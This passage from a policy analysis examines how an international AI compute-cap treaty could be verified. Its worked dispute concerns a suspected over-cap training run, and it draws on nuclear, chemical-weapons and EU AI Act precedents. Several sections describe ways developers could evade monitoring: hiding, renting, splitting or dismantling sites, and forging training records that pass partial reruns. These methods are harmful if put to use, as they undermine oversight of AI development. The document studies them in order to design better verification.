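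These limits are approximate. The 10,000-chip figure rests on one open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the estimates assume that nobody is hiding the site, and Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might conceal even 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, states promise not to use concealment that impedes this kind of monitoring, but a state that is already breaking the compute cap may not keep that promise.

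### The lower the cap, the harder the site is to find

A training run that just exceeds MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP needs about 290 chips for 100 days. Other proposals set the cap at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP. Over the same period, a run just above 10^25 would need 2,900 chips and less than 10 MW, while one just above 10^27 would need 290,000 chips and nearly 400 MW. State A could probably find a building that drew nearly 400 MW before it had analysed any weights. If a run only just exceeded MIRI's cap, however, State A could have a convincing compute estimate without knowing where to send inspectors.

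Technical progress makes this worse. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year. If that continued, the power needed for the 45 MW run would fall below 10 MW in a little over three years. Better training methods would also give governments a reason to lower the cap.

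Negotiators who choose a low cap should let the accuser make some requests before it has found a hidden building. A low cap may still be the right choice, because a high one might permit the models that the agreement is meant to prevent.

### Rented chips

The developer may have rented its chips in State C, in which case a search of every data centre in State B would not find them. DePue cites a Wall Street Journal report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance, a Chinese company, to use. The Vanguard notes that Tom's Hardware found no law against Chinese companies renting such chips abroad.

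The draft by Scher and colleagues requires the state where a suspected site is located to grant access, so State A would have to send its request to State C. State C may not have known what the customer was doing and may be glad to clear itself. If it has not joined the agreement, however, it has no duty to admit inspectors. The draft lets the agreement's council ask non-members for information, but they can refuse.

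Renting chips leaves records. The run State A suspects would take about 830,000 chip-hours, and a commercial provider would normally bill for them. An invoice for that amount would be better evidence than the data hall, where the provider may have wiped the disks and rented the chips to someone else. A developer can make these records weaker evidence by renting through intermediaries or dividing the work among several providers, none of which would see the total.

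### Training spread over several sites

Scher and Thiergart describe a training run that needs 100,000 H100s, split among 20 data centres with 5,000 each. Each data centre would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and would be too small for satellites to detect reliably. Even if this cost 30% more than training in one place, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Google has already trained Gemini models across several data centres, though over its own very fast network.

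The training of State B's model could be split among very small groups of chips. Scher and colleagues' draft requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s, and 22 groups of 16 would supply the 350 chips. The draft counts networked chips as one cluster, so this would still be a violation, but no single room would look like a violation. It is uncertain whether a developer could train the model efficiently this way.

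Inspectors may not need to find every site themselves. Developers often link distant sites by having each train a full copy of the model on part of the data and exchange updates with the others. One site might therefore hold the whole model and the network addresses of the other sites. Its records would cover only its own share of the compute, so inspectors would have to use those addresses to trace the other sites and establish the total.

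### A site that no longer exists

A developer can also finish training, move the chips and publish the weights months later. At eight chips to a server, 350 chips fill 44 servers, which a few lorries could carry. The Insider's *Китайский стартап DeepSeek обучил новую ИИ-модель на запрещенных к экспорту в Китай* cites press reports from December 2025 that smugglers had taken servers apart before delivering Blackwell chips to DeepSeek.

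Inspectors would learn little from a room whose computers had been removed, because computing leaves no residue like the uranium particles that IAEA inspectors found in Syria. A heavy power connection and marks from the racks would show that the room had held computers, but not what they were used for. Electricity bills, rental contracts and the logs on any surviving drives would be better evidence.

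Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than data centres, because only a few companies make the chips, while secret data centres may be hard to detect, especially if training is spread over many of them. If the agreement kept a register of chips from the factory onwards, State A could ask where particular chips had been during the suspected run, even if the site had since been emptied. Nvidia was reportedly planning software to track the location of its chips, but Scher and colleagues doubt that such software would withstand a determined state. A register also would not cover chips smuggled before it existed.

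### Choosing what to inspect

State A could ask for access to a single hall. If it chooses the right one, inspectors can go directly to the machines. They might also find a violation without linking the hall to the model, because under Scher and colleagues' draft an undeclared cluster of 350 chips is illegal regardless of its use. But State A would need evidence about that specific building, such as a delivery of servers or a lease in the developer's name. The compute estimate can't provide that evidence, and a wrong guess would expose an innocent owner's secrets and warn the developer.

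Asking to inspect several candidate sites reduces the risk of missing the right one but makes the request look more like a search. If State A has five equally likely candidates, inspecting all of them means entering at least four buildings where the training did not take place. The inspectors would also have to arrive at all five at once, or the operators of the last site would have time to clear it. Scher and colleagues limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one state, so inspecting five sites would use a quarter of the allowance.

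The best site to inspect in this dispute is probably the one State B has already declared. State A doesn't have to find it, and the site's records should show whether it had more computing capacity than the declared run needed. The declared 5 x 10^23 FLOP amounts to about 14,500 chip-days, or 145 chips for 100 days. If the site had only that many chips for that long, it could not have performed the whole suspected run. If it had 350, its operator should be able to explain how the other 205 were used.

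The logs could also show whether training took place elsewhere. A run that started from scratch begins with a model that predicts text no better than chance. If the first entry shows a model that already predicts well, someone had trained it before it reached the site. If the last saved copy does not match the published file, someone changed the model after that copy was saved. Under the draft, the agreement's technical body passes all its monitoring data to the United States and China. If State A were one of them, it could check the data before requesting an inspection and might not need a visit to find this out.

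A clean set of logs would not completely clear State B. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats accounting for the use of known data centres and ruling out hidden ones as separate tasks, and evidence from the declared site helps mainly with the first. A dishonest developer could train a model secretly and stage a smaller run for the monitors. But the staged run would have to end with the same weights as the secret one, which is much harder to achieve than writing a false number on a form.

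State A could instead ask for the developer's records, including purchase orders, cloud invoices, payroll and training logs. The developer's office address is public, and the records may cover rented, scattered and dismantled sites. But the developer can delete or forge them, and they may contain much that is unrelated to the dispute. An invoice is easier to trust if the cloud provider in State C holds a matching copy.

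State A would do best to request the declared site's logs and the developer's chip-use records together, and to name a hidden site only when it has evidence pointing to that building. The agreement must therefore let states request records as well as access to a place. It should also let inspectors follow up on an invoice or network address they find without making a completely new request, since the developer could use the delay to empty the next site.

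## Combining weak indicators into a case

State A has an estimate that puts the model's training 20% above the cap. It may also have customs records, electricity data or a message from one of the developer's employees. None of these would prove a violation alone. The strength of the combined case depends on how often compliant developers produce similar evidence, and on whether several pieces of evidence have the same cause.

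### Prior odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine uncertain evidence. An analyst starts with the prior odds, which express how likely a violation was before anyone looked at the evidence. The analyst then multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence x likelihood ratio

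These numbers are invented, because no cap is in force and nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose developers have published 200 models since a cap took effect, and 10 of them broke it. The prior odds that any one model broke the cap are 10 to 190, or 1 to 19. A forensic test flags 80% of the violators and 16% of the compliant models, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/16, or 5. For a flagged model, the odds rise to 5 to 19, a probability of about 21%.

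Counting the models gives the same answer. The test flags 8 of the 10 violators and about 30 of the 190 compliant models. If State A accused the developers of all 38, about four in five accusations would be false.

This 21% is far below the 67% that State A's laboratory calculated from its estimate and error range alone. That calculation treats all levels of compute as equally plausible beforehand (on a logarithmic scale) and leaves out how rare violations are. If 95% of models comply, an estimate slightly above the cap will more often come from a compliant model whose compute was overestimated than from a violator. A flag with a ratio of 5 would justify 67% only if about 29% of published models had broken the cap.

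The ratio of 5 is also an average over all flagged models, including some with estimates far above the cap. The estimate for State B's model is close to the cap, and the right ratio for it depends on which alternative State A compares with a violation. Given the laboratory's error range, an estimate of 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP is about 7.5 times as probable if the true figure was 1.5 x 10^24 as it would be if the true figure was the 5 x 10^23 that State B declared. But it is only twice as probable as it would be if the true figure was 7 x 10^23, which would mean that State B under-reported a legal run. If State A ignores that possibility, it will overstate the evidence that State B broke the cap.

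### Adding the other indicators

Suppose that State A also finds chip purchases that the developer has not explained, with a ratio of 3, and unusual power use, with a ratio of 2. An insider then reports a hidden training run, with a ratio of 4. If the indicators are independent, State A can multiply all the ratios:

| Evidence counted | Odds that the model broke the cap | Probability |
|---|---|---|
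| Base rate only | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| Forensic flag (5) | 5 to 19 | 21% |
| Unexplained chip purchases (3) | 15 to 19 | 44% |
| Unusual power use (2) | 30 to 19 | 61% |
| Insider's report (4) | 120 to 19 | 86% |

None of the four indicators would persuade a careful reader alone, but together they raise a suspicion from 5% to 86%. The multiplication behind that figure is correct as long as the indicators are independent.

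The chip and power indicators probably aren't independent here. The developer may have an ordinary undeclared data centre that serves customers and has nothing to do with the disputed model. Such a data centre would account for both the chips and the power, because chips use electricity whatever they run. Under MIRI's draft, hiding a cluster of that size would be an offence, but not a breach of the cap.

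Suppose that 30% of violators and 10% of compliant developers have unexplained chips, and that everyone with unexplained chips also shows unusual power use. Both signs appear in 30% of violators and 10% of compliant developers, so their joint ratio is 3, not 6. Once State A knows about the chips, the power use adds no evidence. Counting the two as one indicator lowers the final probability from 86% to 76%. Removing the insider's evidence as well lowers it to 44%, so the case depends heavily on one person even though it seemed to have four indicators behind it.

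State A also has to count what it looked for and did not find. On the same figures, 70% of violators and 90% of compliant developers have no unexplained chips, so a search that finds none has a likelihood ratio of 0.78 and would lower the probability for a flagged model from 21% to 17%. The change is small, but an accuser that records only its successful searches will overstate its case.

The base rate matters even more. If only 2 of the 200 models had broken the cap, the same evidence that gives 76% would give 38%. If 40 had broken it, the evidence would give 94%. Nobody will know the true rate when an agreement starts, so State A should report the whole range. If State A starts with a higher figure for State B because of rumours about smuggled chips, it should not count the chips again as evidence.

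### Chips, power and money

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments watch customs data for imports of advanced chips far beyond what a region's declared facilities need. Such a surplus is less incriminating if regions with no secret training run often have one too. The research group C4ADS (2026) identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that traders diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. At the H100 price given by Scher and colleagues, that sum would buy roughly 430 H100s, more than the 350 that could have done the suspected run in 100 days.

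Those buyers had a reason to hide their purchases from Washington whether or not they would have broken a compute cap. In a country under export controls, many compliant developers may therefore have chips they would rather not explain, and the ratio for unexplained purchases could be close to 1. It may also be hard to tell whose chips they are. C4ADS notes that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2022 and 2025, has a web of owners who may have ties to China.

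Banks could report suspicious payments for AI hardware, as they already do for suspected money laundering. Wasil and colleagues recommend checking these reports against customs records, which is a good way to catch forged invoices. But a bank transfer, an invoice and a customs form for the same servers all document one purchase, so if all three are genuine, they should count as one indicator.

A data centre's energy use can in principle be used to estimate how many operations it performs, but Wasil and colleagues warn that coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. The load State A is looking for could be mistaken for a supermarket's, so even the invented ratio of 2 may be too high. A monthly total also doesn't show whether the chips trained a model or answered customers' questions.

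Wasil and colleagues compare a combination of methods to slices of Swiss cheese, in which one slice covers the holes in another. This works against a careless violator, but a careful one could evade customs checks, energy monitoring and whistleblower schemes at the same time by using older or domestically made chips, putting them inside a power plant and employing very few people. If State A then found nothing through any of the three, it would have learned little about whether State B was innocent.

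### How much a state could hide

*AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the AI Futures Project, is a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. The forecasting group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. A supplement considers how much computing power China could secretly divert if it began a competent effort a year before the deal. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional Research for Plan A*, China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% range) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation".

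According to Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, mostly because the chips are in enormous data centres or listed in manufacturers' customer records. The remaining 1.5% is near the top of the supplement's range. Alexander wrote some of Plan A, so his summary is not independent support for the figure.

The supplement's median was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that somebody would discover the project later. That is more than 4,000 times what State B's developer would have needed. A monitoring system that missed far less than 1% of the world's chips could still miss this run, so State A having no sign of diverted chips is very weak evidence that State B is innocent.

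The analysis can't supply a likelihood ratio or a base rate, though, because it estimates how much a government could hide, not how often governments would try or how often honest ones would look guilty. Its authors also had different intuitions about covert projects and still describe their uncertainty as substantial. They consider when evidence would become unambiguous, but not how many ambiguous clues, the kind State A has, a hidden project would produce before then.

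### Insiders

An insider can tell State A what satellite images can't show, such as which building to enter and who has the logs. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and at least 90% knew the general nature and scale of the wrongdoing.

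Beri and Baker sampled only people whose reports succeeded, and mostly famous ones, so their results don't show that 90% of insiders' reports are reliable. They can't say how many employees misunderstood what they saw, or lied. The US Securities and Exchange Commission received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and gave awards to 47 whistleblowers. These figures suggest how much sifting an AI agency would have to do, but they don't provide a false-tip rate, because a true tip may duplicate another or never lead to a penalty.

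Motive doesn't separate good reports from bad ones very well. The whistleblowers in the sample were all chosen because their reports had succeeded, and while at least 87% seemed to act partly on moral grounds, at least a third also had a grudge. State A should therefore not dismiss an informant for disliking the boss. The informant's knowledge is a better guide. Inspectors can check a start date, a chip count or the hash of an unpublished checkpoint, but not a bare assertion that "everyone knows" about a secret run.

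If State A's laboratory publishes its estimate and an employee comes forward with the same figure a week later, the employee may have read it in the news. A dated message sent before publication would be much stronger evidence, even if it contained less information.

Retaliation will keep some insiders quiet. Between 57% and 67% of the people in Beri and Baker's sample suffered it, and four received death threats. Most faced an employer, but a whistleblower in State B might face the security services. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear because it depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are.

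MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) is more optimistic, but it considers a much larger operation, with frontier-scale training spread across tens of thousands of small clusters. Technicians would have to visit all of these clusters, and the paper argues that nobody could guarantee that every technician would stay silent. That seems right, and if no technician had reported such an operation after a year, this would be good evidence that it did not exist. A few trusted engineers could look after 350 chips, so a lack of reports would be much weaker evidence against an operation of that size.

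Combining indicators is most useful when the links between them are themselves evidence, as in MIRI's case. A developer could deny that any one small cluster was part of something bigger. But if State A found twenty clusters that exchanged traffic and were secretly paid for by the same party, those links would be far more incriminating than the clusters themselves.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* counts whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence as three of six "largely independent" layers of verification. But all three may rely on one person. An engineer could talk to a foreign intelligence service, write to the whistleblower office and then repeat the story in an interview, which would give State A three reports from one witness.

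### How the IAEA evaluates a state

The IAEA has long had to draw conclusions from mixed evidence. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how the agency looks for undeclared sites by combining tips from national intelligence agencies with its own limited information, then investigates the places it suspects. This is part of a wider assessment called state evaluation, in which analysts compare a country's declarations with inspection results, satellite pictures, trade data, scientific publications and information from other governments. They also identify the ways the country could obtain material for a weapon, and look for signs of each.

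Analysts at the International Atomic Energy Agency ask whether everything known about a state is consistent, and do not normally multiply likelihood ratios. A purchase of special steel, for example, may mean nothing until an analyst notices that no declared facility could use it. The Agency developed this approach in response to its failure to notice Iraq's secret nuclear programme before 1991.

Baker finds no known major failures in the Agency's system where an Additional Protocol gives it wider access. That is encouraging, but there have been few known attempts to cheat under that system, and an undetected violation would not appear in the record. We also learn little from the record about false alarms.

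Some member states distrust the method. Between 2012 and 2014, Russia led objections to the Secretariat's plans to base more of its inspections on these evaluations. The critics feared that officials' impressions of a country would replace uniform rules, and that hostile governments would influence those impressions by choosing what intelligence to share. In 2014 the Agency responded by listing six factors, which it called objective, that it would use to adapt inspections to a state. They include the state's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation.

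The reply deals with part of the complaint by limiting what officials may consider when they plan inspections, but the evaluations remain confidential, so a state can't see how much a particular tip counted. The reply also doesn't remove the problem of selection. A country with powerful enemies attracts more satellites and informants, so it produces more anomalies than an equally innocent country that nobody is watching. An AI agency could correct for this only by recording how hard it had looked at each state, including the searches that found nothing.

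### Iraq, 2002–03

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the US-led invasion of March 2003, found some old chemical munitions but no stockpiles, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

Analysts had reasons to be suspicious. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden its earlier nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors for years, so a high prior probability was defensible. But analysts greatly overestimated how much the new evidence added.

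Almost a hundred intelligence reports on mobile biological weapons laboratories came from a single Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, who later admitted that he had invented the story. German intelligence controlled access to him, and the American analysts who relied on his claims could not question him. An Iraqi major seemed to confirm the account, but his report stayed in circulation even though the Defense Intelligence Agency had already labelled him a fabricator. If an analyst gave each of a hundred reports a likelihood ratio of only 1.1 and multiplied the ratios as if the reports were independent, the odds would rise by a factor of more than 13,000, which a single unreliable source can't justify.

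Iraq had also tried to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Centrifuge specialists at the US Department of Energy thought they were more likely to be for artillery rockets, which Iraq was known to make from similar tubes. The attempted purchase was well documented, but Iraq would have been about as likely to make it for either purpose. The IAEA investigated in Iraq and reported in March 2003, before the invasion, that the tubes were probably for rockets.

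Satellite pictures seemed to show more activity around suspected chemical weapons sites, including tanker trucks of a type that analysts associated with such weapons. A presidential commission found in 2005 that part of the apparent increase arose because satellites had begun to photograph those sites more often. The trucks also had innocent uses, such as fighting fires.

Under Bayes' rule, if finding a weapon would raise the probability of a secret programme, a proper search that finds none has to lower it, at least slightly. Many analysts who assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons instead took the lack of finds as a sign of successful concealment. The Senate's intelligence committee reported in 2004 that analysts had also built new judgements on earlier ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. State A would make the same mistake if it gave a range of 6 x 10^23 to 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP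 in one memo and referred simply to "State B's illegal run" in the next.

### Safeguards

Before State A adds anything up, it should write down the innocent and less serious explanations by name and ask how well each one predicts each indicator. For this dispute, part of the list might look like this:

| Indicator | Run above the cap | Ordinary undeclared data centre | Further training of an older model |
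|---|---|---|---|
| Compute estimate above the cap | Expected | Unlikely | Expected |
| Unexplained chips and power | Likely | Expected | No more likely than usual |
| Insider's report of a hidden run | Possible | Possible, if the insider misunderstood | Unlikely |

An ordinary data centre would explain the chips, and further training of an older model would explain the estimate, but neither explains both. If State B has not broken the cap, both of these unrelated explanations may have to be true, or the laboratory may have to be wrong, which strengthens State A's case. The table also suggests what to look for next. Customer invoices would support the data-centre explanation, and a lineage test that found an ancestor would support the further-training explanation.

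Source tracing would have prevented much of the trouble over Curveball. For every item, State A should record who first observed the fact, when, and what that person had already heard. Items with the same origin then count as one. This includes State A's own information coming back to it, as when it briefs a journalist and its next report cites the resulting article as confirmation. A government may have to hide an informant's name from other states, but it can still tell an international agency that reports 3, 7 and 12 came from the same person.

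A separate team should receive the same raw material and try to build the best case that State B complied. A team that sees only the finished report can do little more than correct its wording. The separate team also needs a guarantee that decision-makers will see its conclusion. The 2002 assessment of Iraq contained dissents from the State Department's intelligence bureau and, on the aluminium tubes, from the Department of Energy, but they did not change the main judgement.

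State A's request should therefore give both teams' probabilities and explain the difference. If the main team says 76% and the dissenting team says 44% because it doesn't believe the insider, everyone can see that they disagree about one witness.

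## Asking the accused developer and its state for an explanation

State A's two teams have had to judge the training run without the developer's records. A request for clarification lets State B produce them before anyone demands an on-site inspection, and a good answer could end the dispute quickly. Even an incomplete answer is useful if the request was specific enough for everyone to see what State B left out.

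### Deadlines for an answer

The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* lets a party question another government directly. That government must reply within 10 days with enough information to answer the concern and an explanation of how the information resolves it.

A party can also send its questions through the Executive Council. The Council forwards them within 24 hours, the accused state has 10 days to answer, and the Council passes the answer on within another 24 hours. If the asking state finds the answer inadequate, it can request another. The Council may then have the Director-General set up a group of experts to examine the available information and write a factual report. If the report doesn't resolve its doubts, the asking state can request a special session of the Council. It can also request one of the Conference, in which all parties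 sit, if its doubts need urgent attention or remain 60 days after it went to the Council. Either body may recommend measures.

The article sets no deadline for the further answer or the experts' report. It also gives the experts no right to enter buildings or demand documents, so they have little to examine if the state reveals nothing.

Scher and colleagues keep the outline of this procedure but shorten the deadlines. State A would notify State B and send a copy to the agreement's Director-General and Executive Council. State B would have to acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within 5 days. The drafters halved the Convention's 10 days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even 5 may be too long. If the answer doesn't resolve the matter, the Council can ask the agreement's technical body to compile more documents, hold closed technical sessions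 and recommend a solution.

The Convention does not require clarification before an inspection, but the AI draft is less clear. The draft's article on disputes lists an inspection request as an option if the clarification exchange fails, while its article on inspections lets a party request one on credible information, with no mention of asking first. Negotiators should state explicitly that a party need not ask first, because asking warns the developer and gives it time to delete its logs.

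Neither dispute article requires the accused state to preserve its records while it prepares an answer. An AI agreement could do so by requiring State B to send hashes of its training logs, checkpoints and invoices with its 36-hour acknowledgement. The hashes would reveal nothing about the files' contents but would expose any later change. State B could still forge the files before hashing them, though 36 hours is not long to forge a consistent set.

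### The Navalny questions

In August 2020, the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill in Russia. After he was flown to Berlin, German military chemists detected a Novichok nerve agent, and the OPCW confirmed the finding that October. Russia was the first to invoke Article IX. It gave Germany 10 days to hand over all its information on the case, according to Interfax's *Moscow demands Berlin provide all info on Navalny case within 10 days*.

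In October 2021, Britain and 44 other states asked Russia what it had done about the poisoning, what its investigations had concluded, what it would do next, and where its planned cooperation with the OPCW stood. Meier and Kelle (2021) point out that this was mild, because the 45 states treated the matter as a possible failure to enforce the Convention at home rather than as the use of a chemical weapon by the Russian state. This offered Moscow a way to save face.

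Russia replied two days later with a 235-page document of official correspondence, news articles and questions from the German parliament, and added its own questions for the Western governments. Russia's envoy told the state news agency TASS that the reply was ahead of the deadline (*Russia presents response on Navalny case to 45 countries’ request*). Britain, France, Germany and Sweden answered Russia's questions on 18 October, also on time. France said it was up to Russia to investigate a crime on its own territory. According to Meduza's *Germany, UK, France, and Sweden reply to Russia’s questions about Navalny’s poisoning* (2021), Sweden referred a question about the chemical's formula to Germany.

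By November, the two sides were citing the same clause against each other. The United Kingdom (2021) said that Russia had "made no attempt to answer the four questions" and had not met Article IX's requirement to provide enough to resolve the matter. In its *Request for Circulation of a Document at the Ninety-Ninth Session* (2021), the Russian Federation quoted the same requirement and complained that it had received no reasonable responses. Article IX requires a sufficient answer, but it does not specify who decides whether an answer is sufficient in an exchange between governments.

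Navalny died in a Russian prison in 2024. In February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden concluded that he had been poisoned there with epibatidine, a toxin associated with dart frogs (UK government's *Statement to the 111th session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*). Russia called the claims "absurd insinuations" and argued that the toxin fell outside the Chemical Weapons Convention (Kyiv Post's *‘Absurd Insinuations’*).

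This time the five states went through the Council. They submitted their request on 5 March, Russia responded on 13 March, and France sent another note on 4 May (OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026)). They were also blunter than before, with Germany (2026) telling the Council that Russia had developed "a second, undeclared chemical weapons programme". This worked no better than their earlier, milder approach. In July, the EU imposed sanctions on six Russians whom it linked to the development of the toxin (Eunews' *The EU Council imposes sanctions on six people involved in Navalny’s poisoning* (2026)), while Russia's envoy maintained that his country provides all clarifications on time (RIA Novosti's *Постпред при ОЗХО опроверг утверждения о неготовности России сотрудничать* (2026)). In November, Britain was still accusing Russia of both poisonings.

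Russia met its deadlines in both years, so an AI agreement shouldn't treat punctuality as a sign of cooperation. State A would do better to request named files than to ask State B for an account of what happened. It is easy to check whether State B has handed over the log of training tokens, but harder to settle whether 235 pages answer a question about "steps taken". The agreement's technical body should confirm which of the requested files it has received, and counter-questions should not suspend the deadline. These measures would not have made Russia cooperate, and Meier and Kelle think the case shows the limits of multilateral procedures against an uncooperative great power. But requests for named files would have made Russia's refusal harder to dispute.

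### The EU's AI Act

In treaty clarification procedures, governments question each other, although the developer usually has the records. The closest procedure in force for AI, in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, allows the European Commission to question the developer directly.

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Crossing this threshold is legal but brings extra duties. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It may argue that, because of its particular characteristics, the model poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands. A developer whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give new reasons.

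That right concerns the model's risks. If the developer's compute figure were in doubt, the case might instead start with the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The panel can send the Commission a reasoned alert when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification, and it could base that alert on a forensic compute estimate. The Commission can then demand documents and other information from the developer, stating its purpose, a deadline, and the fines for misleading answers. If the material is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model and, if necessary, its source code. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

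The Commission can therefore decide whether an answer is good enough and punish a bad one, which nobody could do in the exchange between Russia and the 45 states. Rival governments are unlikely to give an international body that much power over their companies. The right to evaluate a model also does not include the right to search the data centre where the developer trained it.

State B's model would not reach the threshold in any case, because even the top of State A's range, 2.4 x 10^24 FLOP, is less than a quarter of it. There is also little practice to learn from, because the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026 and had been in force for less than four months by late November.

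### What the developer can hand over

State B's declaration implies about 10 trillion training tokens, while State A's laboratory inferred 25 trillion. The developer could answer with several kinds of record:

| Record | What it would establish | What it would expose | How a developer could fake it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training log | Dates, number of tokens, chips used | Training methods and hardware problems | Easily, unless it has to match meters or invoices |
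| Data manifest (a list of the training texts and their order) | Which texts the model saw, and how often | Data sources, including pirated or personal material | By leaving out texts or repeat passes |
| Checkpoints | How the model developed, and from what starting point | Intermediate models and clues to the training methods | With difficulty, since each has to work as a plausible, partly trained model |
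| Complete transcript that others can rerun | That the stated procedure produces these weights | Nearly everything, including data and code | Possible against weak checks |
| Teacher model and its saved outputs | That distillation could explain the performance | The supplier, and perhaps a breach of its terms | By generating the outputs after the accusation |

A developer that has already published its model has less to lose by showing checkpoints, since anyone can download the better, finished version. The data and code are more sensitive. State B might prefer to show them only to the agreement's technical body, but the draft's rule on sharing data would give them all to State A if State A were the United States or China. A better rule would let the technical body examine the files on State B's premises and report only the results.

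The technical body monitored the declared run, so it should have its own measurements of when the chips were running and how much power they drew. State B can also use these to support its own files. A log that agrees with the measurements is much better evidence than a log without that support.

### Rerunning part of the training

A training transcript contains the starting weights, the data in order, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. In *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues proposed that a verifier rerun selected stretches between checkpoints and check whether they lead to the recorded result. The verifier has to tolerate small differences because chips can round numbers differently. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) showed that an attacker could produce false records that passed this test with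 much less computation than real training.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). The developer commits to its random seed in a way the verifier can confirm, which makes it harder for the developer to pass off secretly trained weights as a random starting point. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint was just trained on the data the transcript lists for it, since a model temporarily predicts its most recent training text unusually well. The checks caught every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning, but the experiments used language models much smaller than State B's.

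Exact reruns would remove the tolerance that a forger can exploit. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh controlled the rounding so that three types of Nvidia chip produced identical results. Their largest language model had 117 million parameters, and State B's model is almost 70 times as large. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* still lists as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to fool partial reruns.

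Suppose State B's developer saved its model often enough to divide the run into 1,000 equal stretches, and forged 10 of them. A verifier who reran 50 stretches at random would have about a 40% chance of finding at least one forgery, and one who reran 300 would have about a 97% chance. The smaller check would take 2.5 x 10^22 FLOP, or five days on the 145 chips that could have performed the declared run in 100 days, and the larger one would take a month. Starting with the stretches in which the weights changed most, as Jia and colleagues suggest, should catch crude forgeries sooner. Even so, a five-day deadline would give State B enough time to deliver a transcript but would leave too little time for anyone to check it properly.

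Cryptography could in principle let a developer prove that it followed a procedure without revealing its data, but generating such a proof for a large model would currently take too long. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports a proving time of about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters. If State B's developer processed 4 million tokens per step, training on 10 trillion tokens would take 2.5 million steps. At that rate, the proof would take about 71 years, even if each step took no longer to prove for a model 800 times as large.

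If a genuine transcript started from random values and reached the published weights after 10 trillion tokens, it would clear State B of exceeding the cap with this model, and State A's laboratory would have to accept that its estimate was wrong. The transcript would not show what else the developer's chips had done, such as training a secret teacher model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* therefore proposes combining reruns with power measurements and other sensor data, to check that the declared work accounts for all the computing at a site. But its proposals are for operations with thousands of chips running for months, and may need adapting for a few hundred chips.

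### How much of the method State B may see

State B can't properly rebut a figure of 1.2 x 10^24 FLOP if it doesn't know how State A's laboratory got it. The laboratory may have used unsuitable reference models or misjudged the quality of the training data, and State B's experts are the most likely to notice. But if State A explains the method in full, every developer also learns which traces to remove next time.

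Russia made a similar complaint in its 2021 questions, asking why its specialists still had not received the formula of the chemical allegedly found in Navalny's samples. The complaint was probably insincere, but it sounded reasonable and gave Russia a way to avoid the four questions it was supposed to answer. An accuser that withholds its method gives the accused state the same excuse.

Disclosure does not weaken the case against a model that is already public, because State A has a hash of the file and State B can't change how it was trained. It does make later investigations harder when they rely on tests that work only if developers don't know about them, such as tests for traces that reveal the type of chip. State A could keep such tests secret and use them to decide which models to investigate further, but it should base a formal accusation on methods it is willing to show.

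If State A insists on keeping part of its method secret, State B can still test how reliable the method is. The technical body could give the laboratory a set of models whose training history only the body knew, including some that State B had chosen. The laboratory would estimate the compute used to train each model, and both states would see the errors. The results wouldn't show why the method might have failed on State B's own model, so the technical body's experts should also examine the code in a closed session.

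### Outside evaluators

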